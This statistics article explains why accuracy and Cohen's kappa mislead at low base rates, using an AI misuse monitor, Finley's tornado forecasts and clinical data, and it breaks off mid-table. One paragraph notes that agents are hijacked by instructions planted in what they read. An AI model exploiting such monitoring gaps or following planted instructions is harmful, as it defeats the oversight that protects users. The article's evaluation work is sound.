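# Choosing evaluation metrics for rare-event detectors: kappa, precision and specificity at low base rates

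## What is a rare-event detector, and what do its basic scores measure?

A rare-event detector is a procedure that examines cases one by one and flags those that look like instances of something uncommon. Examples include screening tests for rare diseases, tornado forecasts and banks' fraud checks on card payments. Companies that offer AI systems to the public now run detectors too. A *monitor* is a detector that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags suspected *events*. An event is whatever the monitor is meant to find, such as a session in which somebody uses the system to write malware.

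When events are very rare, a detector can do well on some familiar scores and badly on others. The same monitor can catch 95% of the events and classify 99% of all sessions correctly, while more than nine in ten of its alerts are false. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is also low. These figures are all correct but have different denominators, and knowing the denominators clears up most of the confusion about rare-event detectors.

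### What a misuse monitor does

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three components: the part of the record it sees, the messages at which it makes an assessment, and the function that turns what it sees into a suspicion score. In the paper's experiments, the score runs from 1 to 10. The monitor flags a conversation as soon as the score reaches a *threshold*, which the operator sets taking into account how many false alarms the human reviewers can handle. A lower threshold catches more events but also raises more false alarms.

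Companies handle flags differently. According to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI runs automated systems (classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and others) over user content and behaviour, and trained staff then read each flagged account or conversation in context. They may find a violation, send the case on for closer investigation or dismiss it. Users who lose their accounts can appeal. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers, which are versions of its Claude models, that check for particular kinds of violation during a conversation. A flag from one of these can change Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it, presumably before any person has looked.

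The *base rate*, also called prevalence, is the share of all cases that are events. In live AI traffic it can be tiny. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.05% contain indications of suicidal thinking or intent. These are signs of distress, not misuse, but they illustrate the scale. The base rate also depends on the unit counted. Among users active in a given week, the estimates are 0.07% and 0.15%, though the second covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a somewhat narrower category. OpenAI adds that small differences in how one measures such rare events can change the reported numbers considerably.

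### The two-by-two table

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful, a base rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that someone has given every session a *reference label*, harmful or harmless, which counts as the truth when scoring the detector. Every session then falls into one of four cells.

| | Harmful sessions (events) | Harmless sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 true alerts | 999 false alarms | 1,094 |
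| Not flagged | 5 misses | 98,901 correct silences | 98,906 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Textbooks call the table's four cells true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. Each basic score is one cell, or a sum of cells, divided by a total.

| Score | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all sessions that are events | 100 / 100,000 | 0.1% |
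| Flag rate | share of all sessions that the monitor flags, rightly or wrongly | 1,094 / 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Sensitivity (recall, true positive rate) | share of events that the monitor flags | 95 / 100 | 95% |
| Specificity | share of harmless sessions that the monitor leaves alone | 98,901 / 99,900 | 99% |
| False positive rate | share of harmless sessions that the monitor flags | 999 / 99,900 | 1% |
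| Precision (positive predictive value) | share of flagged sessions that are events | 95 / 1,094 | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | share of all sessions that the monitor gets right | 98,996 / 100,000 | 99.0% |

The false positive rate is 1 minus specificity, so the two carry the same information. People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of alerts that are false, which is a serious mistake. Both fractions have the 999 false alarms as their numerator, but the false positive rate divides them by the 99,900 harmless sessions, which gives 1%, while the share of false alerts divides them by the 1,094 alerts, which gives 91%.

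### Who needs which score

Someone worried about the harm itself, such as a safety officer or a possible victim, wants to know how many harmful sessions get through. Sensitivity measures this, and here the monitor catches 95 of 100 harmful sessions and misses 5. The share of unflagged sessions that are harmful is a poor substitute, because when harm is rare this share is low even for a useless monitor. It is about 0.005% here (5 in 98,906), and it would be only 0.1% for a monitor that never flagged anything and so caught no harmful sessions.

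For a harmless user, the relevant number is the false positive rate, which is the chance that the monitor flags an innocent session. Here it is one in a hundred. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag over 100 innocent sessions would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100). The errors probably aren't independent. A nurse who asks about overdoses or a security researcher who asks about exploits will get far more false alarms than average, and most other people will get fewer.

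Companies do not usually publish the false positive rate of their live systems, and the figures they do publish cannot replace it. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, and about 0.4% of bans were reversed. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because neither calculation uses the number of harmless accounts. The figures also do not give the precision of a misuse monitor, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions, and it is not known how many wrongly banned users never appealed.

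Precision is the share of alerts that are real, and the flag rate determines how many alerts a reviewer has to read. Of the monitor's 1,094 alerts, 95 are real, so its precision is 8.7%, or between ten and eleven false alarms for each true alert. At five minutes each, the alerts take about 91 hours to review. Reading sessions at random would turn up one harmful session per thousand, so the monitor makes the search about 87 times as productive, and a team that can spare the hours may be quite content. Hardly anyone would accept a system that banned users automatically on the same flags, because it would ban about ten innocent people for each guilty one.

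OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the rare conversations. Similarly, a very good test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

### Why accuracy fails

Accuracy is the score most people would try first, but it is close to useless for rare events. The monitor in the example classifies 98,996 of 100,000 sessions correctly, for an accuracy of 99.0%. A monitor that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.9%, because it would be right about all 99,900 harmless sessions and wrong only about the 100 harmful ones.

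An early example of this trap dates from 1884, when J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in forecasting tornadoes, with accuracies above 95%. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, reconstructs the pooled table from Finley's figures. Out of 2,803 forecasts, 100 were for a tornado, and 28 of those were correct. Tornadoes also struck on 23 occasions when Finley had forecast none. That leaves 2,680 correct forecasts of no tornado, and an accuracy of 96.6%. Two months after the paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2%. Finley's sensitivity was 55% (28 of 51) and his precision 28%, which is not bad for 1884, but the accuracy figure doesn't show it. His precision may even have been a little higher, since he noted that his reporting stations could not cover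 the whole territory, and some of his false alarms may have been tornadoes nobody reported.

A detector has higher accuracy than one that never flags only if its true alerts outnumber its false alarms, meaning its precision is above 50%. Each true alert corrects an error the silent detector would make, and each false alarm adds a new error. The two detectors give the same answer in all other cases. In the running example, the real detector corrects 95 errors and adds 999, for a net loss of 904 correct decisions. Finley corrected 28 errors and added 72. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) constructs an example whose rarity falls between these two, with 100 events among 10,000 cases. The screening model in that example finds 80 of the events but raises 495 false alarms, and its accuracy is 94.9%, compared with 99.0% for a rule that always answers no.

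Accuracy treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. But people set up detectors for rare events because a miss does serious harm, and they will usually accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. How many they should accept depends on the particular harm, and sometimes a false alarm may be judged worse than a miss. According to NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, General William Hazen stopped tornado forecasting in 1887 because of a belief that predicting a tornado would eventually do more harm than the tornado itself. Whether or not he weighed the harms correctly, accuracy doesn't take them into account.

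### Scores within one class and scores that mix the classes

Sensitivity is calculated only from the column of harmful sessions, and specificity and the false positive rate only from the column of harmless ones, so none of the three depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless sessions. Precision and accuracy depend on that ratio because they use cells from both columns.

If the harmless traffic doubles to 199,800 sessions while the harmful sessions stay at 100, a monitor with the same error rates raises 1,998 false alarms instead of 999. Its sensitivity is still 95% and its specificity still 99%, but its precision drops from 8.7% to 4.5%.

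Accuracy is simply an average of the two within-class rates, weighted by how common each class is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \text{base rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{specificity}$$

In the running example, accuracy is 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.98996. Sensitivity has a weight of just 0.001. If the monitor had missed all 100 events but kept the same specificity, accuracy would have fallen by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

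Baygin and colleagues sorted 22 scores by whether they depend on the base rate, then checked the sorting numerically by changing the base rate while holding sensitivity and specificity fixed. Eleven scores changed, including precision, accuracy and Cohen's kappa, and the other eleven did not. In one scenario, sensitivity is 0.80, specificity is 0.90, and the base rate falls from one half to one in a thousand. Precision falls from 0.889 to 0.008, but accuracy rises from 0.850 to 0.900, so anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the detector had improved.

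### Balanced test sets and deployed traffic

All this would matter less if researchers tested detectors on the kind of traffic they will handle in use. They usually don't, because it would take too much labeling. At a base rate of 0.1%, they would have to label about 500,000 sessions to find 500 events. It is much easier to gather or write 500 harmful examples and combine them with 500 harmless ones. Researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity well on such a set, to the extent that the examples are realistic.

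Scores that mix the classes, such as precision, change with the proportion of harmful sessions. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions, the monitor in the running example would produce 475 true alerts, 25 misses, 5 false alarms and 495 correct silences. Its precision would be 475 out of 480, or 99.0%. On the deployed traffic its precision is 8.7%, and only this figure is useful to the reviewer.

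Test sets like this are common in work on AI monitors. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving AI agents. An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks with tools such as email, and an attacker can hijack it by planting instructions in what it reads. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets, and in at least five of the evaluations the share was between 44% and about 50%. None of the eleven evaluations varied this share, but eight reported precision or F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity), which both depend on it. The audit was not a systematic review and may have missed relevant work. Abbasi and colleagues expect successful hijacks to be a small share of sessions in real use, and nobody knows how small.

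The pattern also appears outside work on agents. *Bloom* (2025) reports accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for the safety filters of an AI system meant to help people change their behaviour, using a benchmark with equal numbers of safe and harmful examples in each category of harm. Some researchers guard against the problem. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial service that screens text for harm, reports precision on its balanced sets but warns that this overstates the precision a moderator would see in deployment, and adds estimates for lower base rates. One of the main parts of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues has 582 harmful and 583 benign conversations, and in another part about two thirds of the conversations are harmful. Because misuse is rare in the world and common in a benchmark, Pramod and colleagues leave out F1 and report sensitivity under a cap on the false positive rate.

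Using the within-class rates solves only half of the problem, because test cases also differ in kind from deployed ones. OpenAI deliberately selects difficult conversations for its pre-deployment tests of ChatGPT's replies, and cautions that the error rates on them are not representative of ordinary traffic. A monitor's measured false positive rate will probably be higher than its rate in use if the test set is full of *hard negatives*, harmless cases that resemble events, and lower if the harmless cases are bland. At a low base rate, even a modest discrepancy matters. If the monitor in the example flagged 0.5% of real harmless sessions instead of 1%, it would raise about 500 false alarms and its precision would be 16%, nearly double the earlier figure.

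## Why can Cohen's kappa be low when a detector catches nearly every event?

Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond what the label frequencies would produce by chance. A detector that never flags anything therefore has a kappa of zero, however rare the events are, while its accuracy can be high. Finley's tornado forecasts were 96.6% accurate but have a kappa of 0.36, which seems a fairer summary of them. However, the monitor in the running example has a kappa of only 0.16, even though it catches 95 of 100 harmful sessions.

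### The definition, step by step

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two judges agree when they sort the same cases into categories. Researchers in machine learning later borrowed it to score classifiers, as Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen’s Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, recount. The reference label then takes the place of one judge and the detector takes the place of the other. The definition is

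$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which for a detector is the same as accuracy, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. "Chance" has a narrow meaning here. It refers to a detector that flags just as many cases as the real one but scatters its flags at random.

The monitor agrees with the reference label on 98,996 of the 100,000 sessions, so $p_o$ is 0.98996. To get $p_e$, suppose that somebody scattered the monitor's 1,094 flags at random. Since 0.1% of sessions are harmful, about 1.1 flags would land on harmful sessions. About 98,807.1 harmless sessions would go unflagged. Together these make 98,808.2 agreements, so $p_e$ is 0.98808. Then

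$$\kappa = \frac{0.98996 - 0.98808}{1 - 0.98808} = \frac{0.00188}{0.01192} \approx 0.16$$

Kappa is easier to understand in terms of errors. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the detector's errors to the random flagger's errors.

| | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,094 flags scattered at random | 98.9 | 1,092.9 | 1,191.8 |
| The monitor | 5 | 999 | 1,004 |

The monitor avoids 94 of the random flagger's 99 misses. It also avoids 94 false alarms, because each extra flag on a harmful session means one fewer on a harmless session. But the random flagger had 1,093 false alarms, so the monitor still has 999. Kappa weights both kinds of error equally, and their total falls by only 16%.

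### The formula in detector terms

We can rewrite kappa using the base rate π, the flag rate q and *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In the running example, J is 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.94.

Write s for sensitivity and f for the false positive rate. The share of all sessions that are harmful and flagged is πs, and random flags would make it πq. The excess over chance is π(s − q). The flag rate has two parts, the flags on harmful sessions and the flags on harmless ones, so q = πs + (1 − π)f. Substituting this gives

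$$s - q = (1-\pi)(s - f) = (1-\pi)J$$

and the excess of true alerts is π(1 − π)J. With the number of flags and the number of events held fixed, every extra true alert brings one extra correct silence with it, as in the table above. The total agreement therefore exceeds chance by twice that amount. In the denominator, chance disagreement consists of random flags on harmless sessions, q(1 − π), and harmful sessions that random flags miss, π(1 − q). These add up to π + q − 2πq. The result is

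$$\kappa = \frac{2\pi(1-\pi)J}{\pi + q - 2\pi q}$$

Putting in π = 0.001, q = 0.01094 and J = 0.94 gives 0.001878 / 0.011918, or 0.158. Anyone who has the four cells to hand can skip the rates and use the version that Delgado and Tibau give,

$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{(a+b)(b+d) + (a+c)(c+d)}$$

with a for true alerts, b for misses, c for false alarms and d for correct silences. It gives the same 0.158.

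If a detector's flags are independent of the events, J = 0, so kappa is also 0. At a base rate of one half, the numerator is J/2, and the denominator is 1/2 because the terms in q cancel. Kappa therefore equals J on a balanced test set, whatever the flag rate. For the running example, it would be 0.94.

Monitors operate at low base rates. As π approaches zero with the false positive rate fixed, almost all flags are false alarms and q approaches f. The numerator goes to zero but the denominator doesn't, so kappa goes to zero, roughly as 2πJ/f. Once events are much rarer than false alarms, making them another ten times rarer divides kappa by about ten.

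### The same detector at five base rates

| Base rate | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9700 | 0.5000 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.9860 | 0.8168 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 1% | 0.9896 | 0.9710 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 0.1% | 0.9900 | 0.9881 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 0.9900 | 0.9898 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Sensitivity is 0.95 and specificity 0.99 in every row. As events become rarer, observed agreement rises slightly, but chance agreement rises faster and nearly equals it.

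Kappa changes little as the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, but drops sharply at lower base rates. The drop depends on how large the base rate is relative to the false positive rate. For a detector with J close to 1, kappa is about one half when the base rate is half the false positive rate. In the running example, that base rate is 0.5%, and kappa is 0.48. If the monitor had the same sensitivity but never flagged a harmless session, its kappa would stay close to 0.97 even at very low base rates, because kappa would approach 2s/(1 + s) as the base rate approached zero, where s is the sensitivity.

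The table assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed as the base rate changes, but in practice they may not. *Kappa and base rates* compared diagnoses of drug dependence under two editions of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, at three base rates. Specificity varied with the base rate, although most theoretical discussions treat it as fixed. A monitor's specificity could easily vary too, because traffic with fewer harmful sessions may also contain different harmless ones. Kappa could then fall more or less steeply than the table shows.

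So far the reference label has counted as the truth. If the reference is itself fallible, the fall is worse. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* gives a formula for two observers who are each correct with the same probability, whatever the subject's true status. In the notation used here, with c for the probability of a correct assessment, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{\dfrac{c(1-c)}{(2c-1)^2} + \pi(1-\pi)}$$

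Two human reviewers who are each right 99% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, have a kappa of 0.96 on a balanced sample. On traffic where one session in a thousand is harmful, the same reviewers have a kappa of 0.09, lower than the monitor's. Kappa in this formula is highest when half the cases are positive, so a sample enriched with rare cases gives a higher kappa than the population it came from. A team that measures its reviewers' agreement on a half-and-half sample should not expect the same kappa on live traffic.

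### Why kappa ends up close to F1

The last two columns of the table start slightly apart and then converge because kappa approaches F1 as events and flags become rare. In cell counts, F1 is 2a/(2a + b + c). *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of kappa-like coefficients, notes that F1 leaves out agreements on negative cases. Kappa includes those agreements but subtracts the ones expected by chance, and when events and flags are both rare, chance accounts for nearly all of them.

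Delgado and Tibau prove a result that makes the connection exact. Kappa for a two-by-two table is the harmonic mean of two fractions, which in detector terms turn out to be sensitivity and precision after a correction for chance:

$$\frac{s - q}{1 - q} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\text{precision} - \pi}{1 - \pi}$$

A random flagger flags harmful sessions as often as any others, so its sensitivity equals its flag rate, q, and its precision equals the base rate, π. To correct each of the detector's scores for chance, subtract the random flagger's score and divide by one minus that score. Kappa is the harmonic mean of the corrected sensitivity and precision, while F1 uses the uncorrected values. When q and π are both tiny, the correction is small, so kappa and F1 are almost the same. In the running example, the correction changes sensitivity from 0.950 to 0.949 and precision from 0.087 to 0.086.

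A harmonic mean also stays near the smaller of its two components. The ordinary average of 0.949 and 0.086 is 0.52, but their harmonic mean is 0.16. A harmonic mean can never be more than twice the smaller component, so with a precision of 8.7%, the monitor's kappa would have been low even with perfect sensitivity.

Hripcsak and Rothschild (2005), in *Agreement, the F-Measure, and Reliability in Information Retrieval*, showed that kappa approaches F1 as the number of negative cases grows large. They were concerned with tasks such as searching the internet or marking phrases in a text, where the number of negatives is often not well defined because nobody can say how many phrases an expert declined to mark. Since kappa requires that number and F1 doesn't, their result makes F1 a reasonable substitute in such studies. Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrated the convergence numerically with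 227 joint positives and 31 and 50 disagreements of the two kinds. With 192 joint negatives, kappa is 0.675 and F1 is 0.849. Evans then raised the joint negatives to 39,992 in steps of 200, keeping the other cells fixed, and kappa rose until it nearly equalled F1.

Kappa rises in Evans's demonstration and falls in the table of base rates, although the number of harmless cases grows in both. Evans held the number of false alarms constant, so the false positive rate shrank with every step. A deployed monitor has a roughly constant false positive *rate*, so more harmless traffic brings more false alarms, which lower F1 as well as kappa.

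Kappa and F1 also converge for rare conditions in hospital data. Chen, Faris and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring agreement of administrative data with chart data*, compared the diagnosis codes on 4,008 discharge records from Alberta with a careful review of the patients' charts, for 32 conditions. They reported kappa alongside "positive agreement", which is another name for F1. For the five conditions that the chart reviewers each found in fewer than 2% of patients, the two scores differ by at most 0.01. For AIDS/HIV, both are 0.59. For hypertension, which the reviewers found in 30% of patients, kappa is 0.72 and positive agreement is 0.79.

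This allows a reader to work backwards. If an evaluation of a rare-event detector reports sensitivity and kappa but leaves out precision, one can treat kappa as F1 and solve for it:

$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{\kappa s}{2s - \kappa}$$

For the running example, the formula gives 8.6%, and the true value is 8.7%. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a kappa of 0.40 would have a precision of about 26%. The approximation holds only when events and flags are both rare in the evaluation data, so it does not apply to a balanced benchmark. When both are rare, a detector with high sensitivity and low kappa always has low precision.

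A low kappa is much less informative without the sensitivity. A monitor that flags only 10 of the 100,000 sessions, and is right about 9 of them, would miss 91 harmful sessions. Its kappa would be 0.16, the same as for the monitor that misses 5. The AIDS/HIV figure in Chen's data is also lowered by missed cases. The codes raised no false alarms, but they caught only about 10 of the 24 patients.

### The ceiling under over-flagging

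The monitor raises 1,094 flags for 100 harmful sessions, almost eleven flags for each one. If it caught every harmful session but still raised 1,094 flags, it would have 100 true alerts and 994 false alarms, and its kappa would be 0.17. That is less than 0.01 above its actual kappa, which is already 95% of the maximum possible at this flag rate. The gap between 0.17 and 1 is due entirely to the number of flags.

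When events are rare, this ceiling on kappa is approximately 2/(1 + r), where r is the number of flags per event. The ceiling is about 0.67 for a detector that raises two flags per event, 0.5 for three, and below 0.1 for twenty. An operator who sets a low threshold to miss as few events as possible therefore also lowers the highest kappa the detector can reach.

A detector that flags exactly as many cases as there are events has no such limit. When q equals π, the denominator of the kappa formula becomes 2π(1 − π), which cancels the same factor in the numerator and leaves kappa = J. J is almost the same as sensitivity here, because there are very few false alarms relative to the number of harmless cases. If there are 100 events and a monitor raises 100 flags, 95 of them right, its kappa is about 0.95.

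Such a monitor would be a far better detector than the one in the example, with 5 false alarms in 99,900 harmless sessions instead of 999. Raising the existing monitor's threshold until it produced only 100 flags would probably not achieve this, because it would also remove some true alerts. If 60 of the remaining 100 flags were right, kappa would rise from 0.16 to 0.60, but the monitor would miss 40 harmful sessions instead of 5. Tuning a threshold to maximise kappa can therefore increase the number of harmful sessions missed.

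Over-flagging lowers kappa by adding errors, although it also has a small effect in the other direction. *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) proves that, for a fixed observed agreement, kappa is higher for two judges who use the categories with different frequencies than for two who use them with similar frequencies. Over-flagging makes the frequencies different, but for a fixed number of errors this raises kappa very little when events are rare. If the monitor's 1,004 errors were split evenly into 502 misses and 502 false alarms, with 95 true alerts as before, both sets of labels would contain 597 positives and kappa would be 0.154. With the actual split it is 0.158.

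### Eighty-eight per cent agreement, with a kappa of 0.18 or 0.77

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz et al., 2026) uses data from an animal eye clinic to show how label balance affects kappa. Two veterinary ophthalmologists independently examined the same 60 dogs for an abnormality of the eye's drainage angle, and each eye's grade determined a verdict on whether the dog was fit for breeding. For the left eyes, they agreed on "yes" 52 times and on "no" once, and they disagreed 7 times. Agreement was 88%, but kappa was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.38).

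Kowalska and colleagues then changed the data so that the 53 agreements were 27 "yes" and 26 "no", and left the 7 disagreements as they were. Observed agreement was still 88%, but kappa was now 0.77. High agreement with a low kappa has been known as the "kappa paradox" since 1990, and researchers have long disputed whether it is a fault in kappa at all.

The comparison shows that one cannot infer kappa from the percentage of agreement. It does not isolate the effect of the base rate, however, because balancing the labels this way also changes how well the examiners agree on which dogs to exclude. Their agreement on the "no" verdicts, calculated in the same way as F1, was only 22% in the original data but is 88% in the altered data, so the simulated examiners are much better at recognising the rare category than the real ones were.

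One can instead hold the within-class rates fixed, as in the table of base rates. If the first examiner's verdicts are the reference and "no" is the event, the second examiner agreed on 1 of the 2 events and 52 of the 58 other eyes, so J is 0.40. Kappa on a balanced sample would therefore be 0.40, and the rest of the rise to 0.77 comes from the higher agreement on "no" that the simulation assumed. If the second examiner's verdicts are the reference, J is 0.12 and balancing would lower kappa slightly. Neither value of J is very reliable, and the first rests on only two events.

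Over-flagging can also lower kappa. The first examiner said "no" to 2 left eyes and the second to 7. Even if the second examiner's 7 had included both of the eyes the first said "no" to, kappa would have been only 0.41, the maximum Kowalska and colleagues report for those totals. On the right eyes, "no" verdicts were again a small minority, 7 from one examiner and 6 from the other out of 58. But the examiners disagreed about only one eye, and kappa was 0.91.

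Chen and colleagues balanced their hospital records by drawing equal numbers with and without the diagnosis code. For myocardial infarction, kappa rose from 0.71 in the random sample to 0.88 in the balanced one. The code acts as the detector here, so this amounts to sampling by flag instead of by event. Precision stays at about 93%, but the balanced sample leaves out most of the unflagged records, including most of the missed cases, so the codes' apparent sensitivity rises from 61% to 94%. A monitor's developers would inflate kappa and sensitivity in the same way if they tested it on equal numbers of flagged and unflagged sessions without weighting the unflagged ones back up.

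## Does a low kappa mean that the detector is bad, and do other single scores do better?

The monitor in the running example has a kappa of only 0.16, and the low score is justified because its false alarms outnumber the harmful sessions ten to one. But kappa doesn't show that the monitor misses only 5 in 100 harmful sessions. Researchers have disputed since at least 1990 whether results like this discredit kappa, and several have proposed replacements. Most of the replacements also have serious faults when events are rare, and two popular ones, PABAK and AC1, rank the monitor below one that never flags anything.

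### The two paradoxes

Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti raised the problem in 1990 as a pair of paradoxes about human raters. Two raters can agree on most cases and still have a low kappa if nearly all the cases fall into one category. At a fixed level of agreement, kappa can also be higher when raters say "yes" at different rates than when they say it at similar rates. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, show both effects in tables of 100 cases each.

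| Both say yes | Only rater A says yes | Only rater B says yes | Both say no | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 6 | 45 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 90 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 90% | −0.05 |
| 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 0.13 |
| 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 60% | 0.26 |

The low kappas in the upper part of the table look less paradoxical if one checks how often the raters agreed on the rarer answer, "no". Where kappa is 0.70, both raters said "no" in 45 of the 60 cases in which at least one did. Where kappa is 0.32, both did in only 5 of 20. The raters with the lower kappa clearly agree less about the rarer category, although Baygin and colleagues, who use the same two tables, comment that the lower kappa does not indicate worse raters.

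In the example where kappa is negative, the raters never agreed on a "no". If rater A's labels were the reference and "no" were the event, rater B would be a detector that raised five flags, all false, and missed all five events. The 90% agreement is therefore misleading, and a kappa of about zero is right.

Kappa's behavior in the bottom two rows is harder to defend. Rater A says "yes" 60 times in both. Rater B says "yes" 70 times in the row where kappa is 0.13 and 30 times in the row where it is 0.26. Kappa doubles even though the raters differ more on how common "yes" is, because chance agreement falls from 0.54 to 0.46 as their totals move apart, and more of the observed 60% agreement then counts as real. The effect is negligible for rare events.

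### Dependence on the base rate as information

The biostatistician Werner Vach defended kappa in a 2005 article titled *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Delgado and Tibau criticize kappa, but they list several other authors who consider it useful as long as the reader also looks at how often each category occurs.

On this view, a score that corrects for chance should depend on the base rate. When nearly every session is harmless, two sets of labels will agree on most sessions without any skill, and the score should measure only what skill adds. The same error rates also make a larger share of alerts false when events are rarer. The running monitor's precision falls from 99% on a half-and-half test set to 8.7% on deployed traffic, and its kappa falls from 0.94 to 0.16. A reviewer who has to read the alerts needs to know about this change, and a score that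 stayed at 0.94 would not reflect it.

This seems right, but very different detectors can have the same low kappa. The cautious monitor described earlier raises only 10 flags and misses 91 of the 100 harmful sessions, and its kappa is also 0.16, the same as the running monitor's. The running monitor is suited to human review but not to automatic bans. The cautious monitor could perhaps be trusted with automatic bans, but it would be nearly useless as a safeguard against misuse. A kappa of 0.16 therefore means that the flagged sessions and the harmful sessions overlap poorly, but we can't tell from it whether false alarms or misses are the cause.

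Meteorologists arrived at the same formula long before Cohen. In 1926, Paul Heidke published what is now called the Heidke skill score, for gale warnings. For forecasts of a yes-or-no event, it is identical to kappa, so Finley's tornado forecasts also score 0.36 on it. Gilbert's decisive objection to accuracy does not apply to the Heidke score, because someone who always forecast "no tornado" would score 0.

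The philosopher C. S. Peirce had already proposed in 1884 a measure equivalent to Youden's J, which gives Finley 0.52. Finley's 72 false warnings hardly affect J because they are only 2.6% of the 2,752 occasions without a tornado. They are 72% of his warnings, however, and lower the Heidke score a good deal. Which score is fairer to Finley depends on how much harm a false tornado warning does.

### Two raters, or a detector and the truth

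Part of the dispute arises because people use one formula to measure two different things. Shankar and Bangdiwala distinguish *reliability*, which is agreement between raters when there is no gold standard, from *validity*, which is a rater's agreement with a gold standard. Two psychiatrists who diagnose the same patients, for example, have equal standing, so measuring their agreement is a question of reliability. If one diagnoses depression and the other doesn't, nobody knows who is wrong, so a fair score should stay the same if their diagnoses are swapped.

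Kappa stays the same if the detector's flags and the reference labels are swapped, even though the labels are the standard for judging the detector. Suppose that the 1,094 sessions the running monitor flags were the harmful ones, and that a second monitor flagged the 100 sessions that now count as harmful. The second monitor would have 95 true alerts, 5 false alarms and 999 misses. Its kappa would still be 0.158, although it would miss 91% of the harmful sessions. PABAK, AC1, F1 and the Matthews correlation have the same symmetry, so they would not change either.

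Powers (2012), in *The Problem with Kappa*, compares several kappas and concludes that the symmetric ones, which were designed for raters, do not suit classifiers. He recommends Youden's J instead, which he calls *informedness* and interprets as the share of cases in which the classifier makes an informed decision rather than guessing. To test the scores, he constructs classifiers that answer correctly in 15% of cases and guess in the rest. If 80% of the cases are positive and the guesses are positive 80% of the time, kappa and J are both 0.15. If the guesses are positive only 20% of the time, J is still 0.15, but kappa drops to 0.08.

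The running monitor's J of 0.94 also fits this description. A monitor would get the same results if it classified 94% of sessions correctly and flagged one in six of the rest at random. The rest would include 5,994 harmless sessions, which produce the 999 false alarms, and 6 harmful ones, which produce 1 hit and 5 misses. So a detector can be informed 94% of the time and still have its true alerts far outnumbered by false alarms from guessing on the other 6%, which J alone would not reveal. Powers says he is interested in how effective a classifier is overall, not in how well it suits a particular weighting of errors, but someone who has to staff a review team can hardly ignore the work that false alarms create.

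Delgado and Tibau have a different objection, that a worse classifier can get a higher kappa even when researchers compare classifiers on the same reference labels. This answers a reply they anticipate, that a base rate shared by all the classifiers cannot distort the ranking. One of their examples has one true alert, one false alarm, one correct silence and a growing number of misses. With 4 misses, kappa is −0.21. With 100, it rises to −0.02, while the Matthews correlation, which they prefer, falls from −0.30 to −0.49.

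The result is correct, but it has little bearing on a working monitor. Each of their examples of a worse classifier with a higher kappa involves a negative kappa, which means a classifier does worse than chance. For a yes-or-no detector with a positive kappa, an extra miss or false alarm always lowers kappa, because it never increases the numerator of the cell-count formula and always increases the denominator. The asymmetry between misses and false alarms is a much better reason to be wary of kappa.

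### The alternatives, and a monitor that never flags

Any replacement for kappa should at least rank a useful detector above one that does nothing. The table gives scores for the running monitor, the cautious monitor with its 10 flags, and a silent monitor that flags nothing, on the same 100,000 sessions. The last two columns give scores for Finley and for a forecaster who always says "no tornado".

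| Score | Running monitor | Cautious monitor | Silent monitor | Finley | Always "no tornado" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.966 | 0.982 |
| Kappa (Heidke) | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
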